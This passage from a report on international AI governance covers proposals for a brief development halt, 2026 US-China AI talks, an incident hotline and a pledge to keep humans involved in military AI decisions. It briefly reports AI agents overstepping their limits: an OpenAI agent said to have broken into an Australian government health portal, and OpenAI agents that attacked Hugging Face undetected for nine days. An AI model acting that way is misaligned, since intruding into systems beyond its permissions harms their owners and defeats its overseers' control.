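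A month is very short for this much work. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 lasted two months, even though the great powers had drafted much of the text the year before. Choosing when to call the halt is harder still. The panel would have to wait until leaders believed an explosion was coming, but act before one country had such a lead that it could ignore whatever it had signed. In the worked example, the panel would have about six months between the first faint signs and an almost fivefold pace, and might spend half of that waiting for an assessment like METR's. If progress were faster, the right moment might never come. Calling a halt too early would also make governments less willing to agree to another.

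States could combine parts of these designs. If they drafted treaties now, a month's halt might be enough to finish them and could also give inspectors time to set up a longer slowdown. Sabotage would probably remain a threat even if no state adopted it as a policy.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun with talks and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same month, and the two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

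ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but didn't adopt it. The two governments were able to agree on the arrangement even though they used different names for the technology.

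The United States and China still had to settle what their AI incident channel was for. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. A researcher cited in the same article worried that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a similar case in Australia, an American ally, which said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

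VOA also quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A hotline can't help until someone knows what to report, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government would have spent those nine days guessing who was responsible, even with a working hotline.

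The two sides had similar plans for November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release, how to preserve human control and how to report serious incidents directly. He didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists goals including a shared scale for grading AI risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country doesn't. Both goals concern what countries observe and how they respond, and neither requires a shared forecast.

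Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI to prevent safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers many more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and one person approving hundreds of targets an hour might satisfy the new commitment.

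None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that his administration tightened export controls that same week to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reports. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He explained that China is near enough to the United States in AI to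 believe it can catch up.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. A working channel would need a short definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one and a duty officer in each capital. The two countries could agree on all three while each still hoped to win the race.
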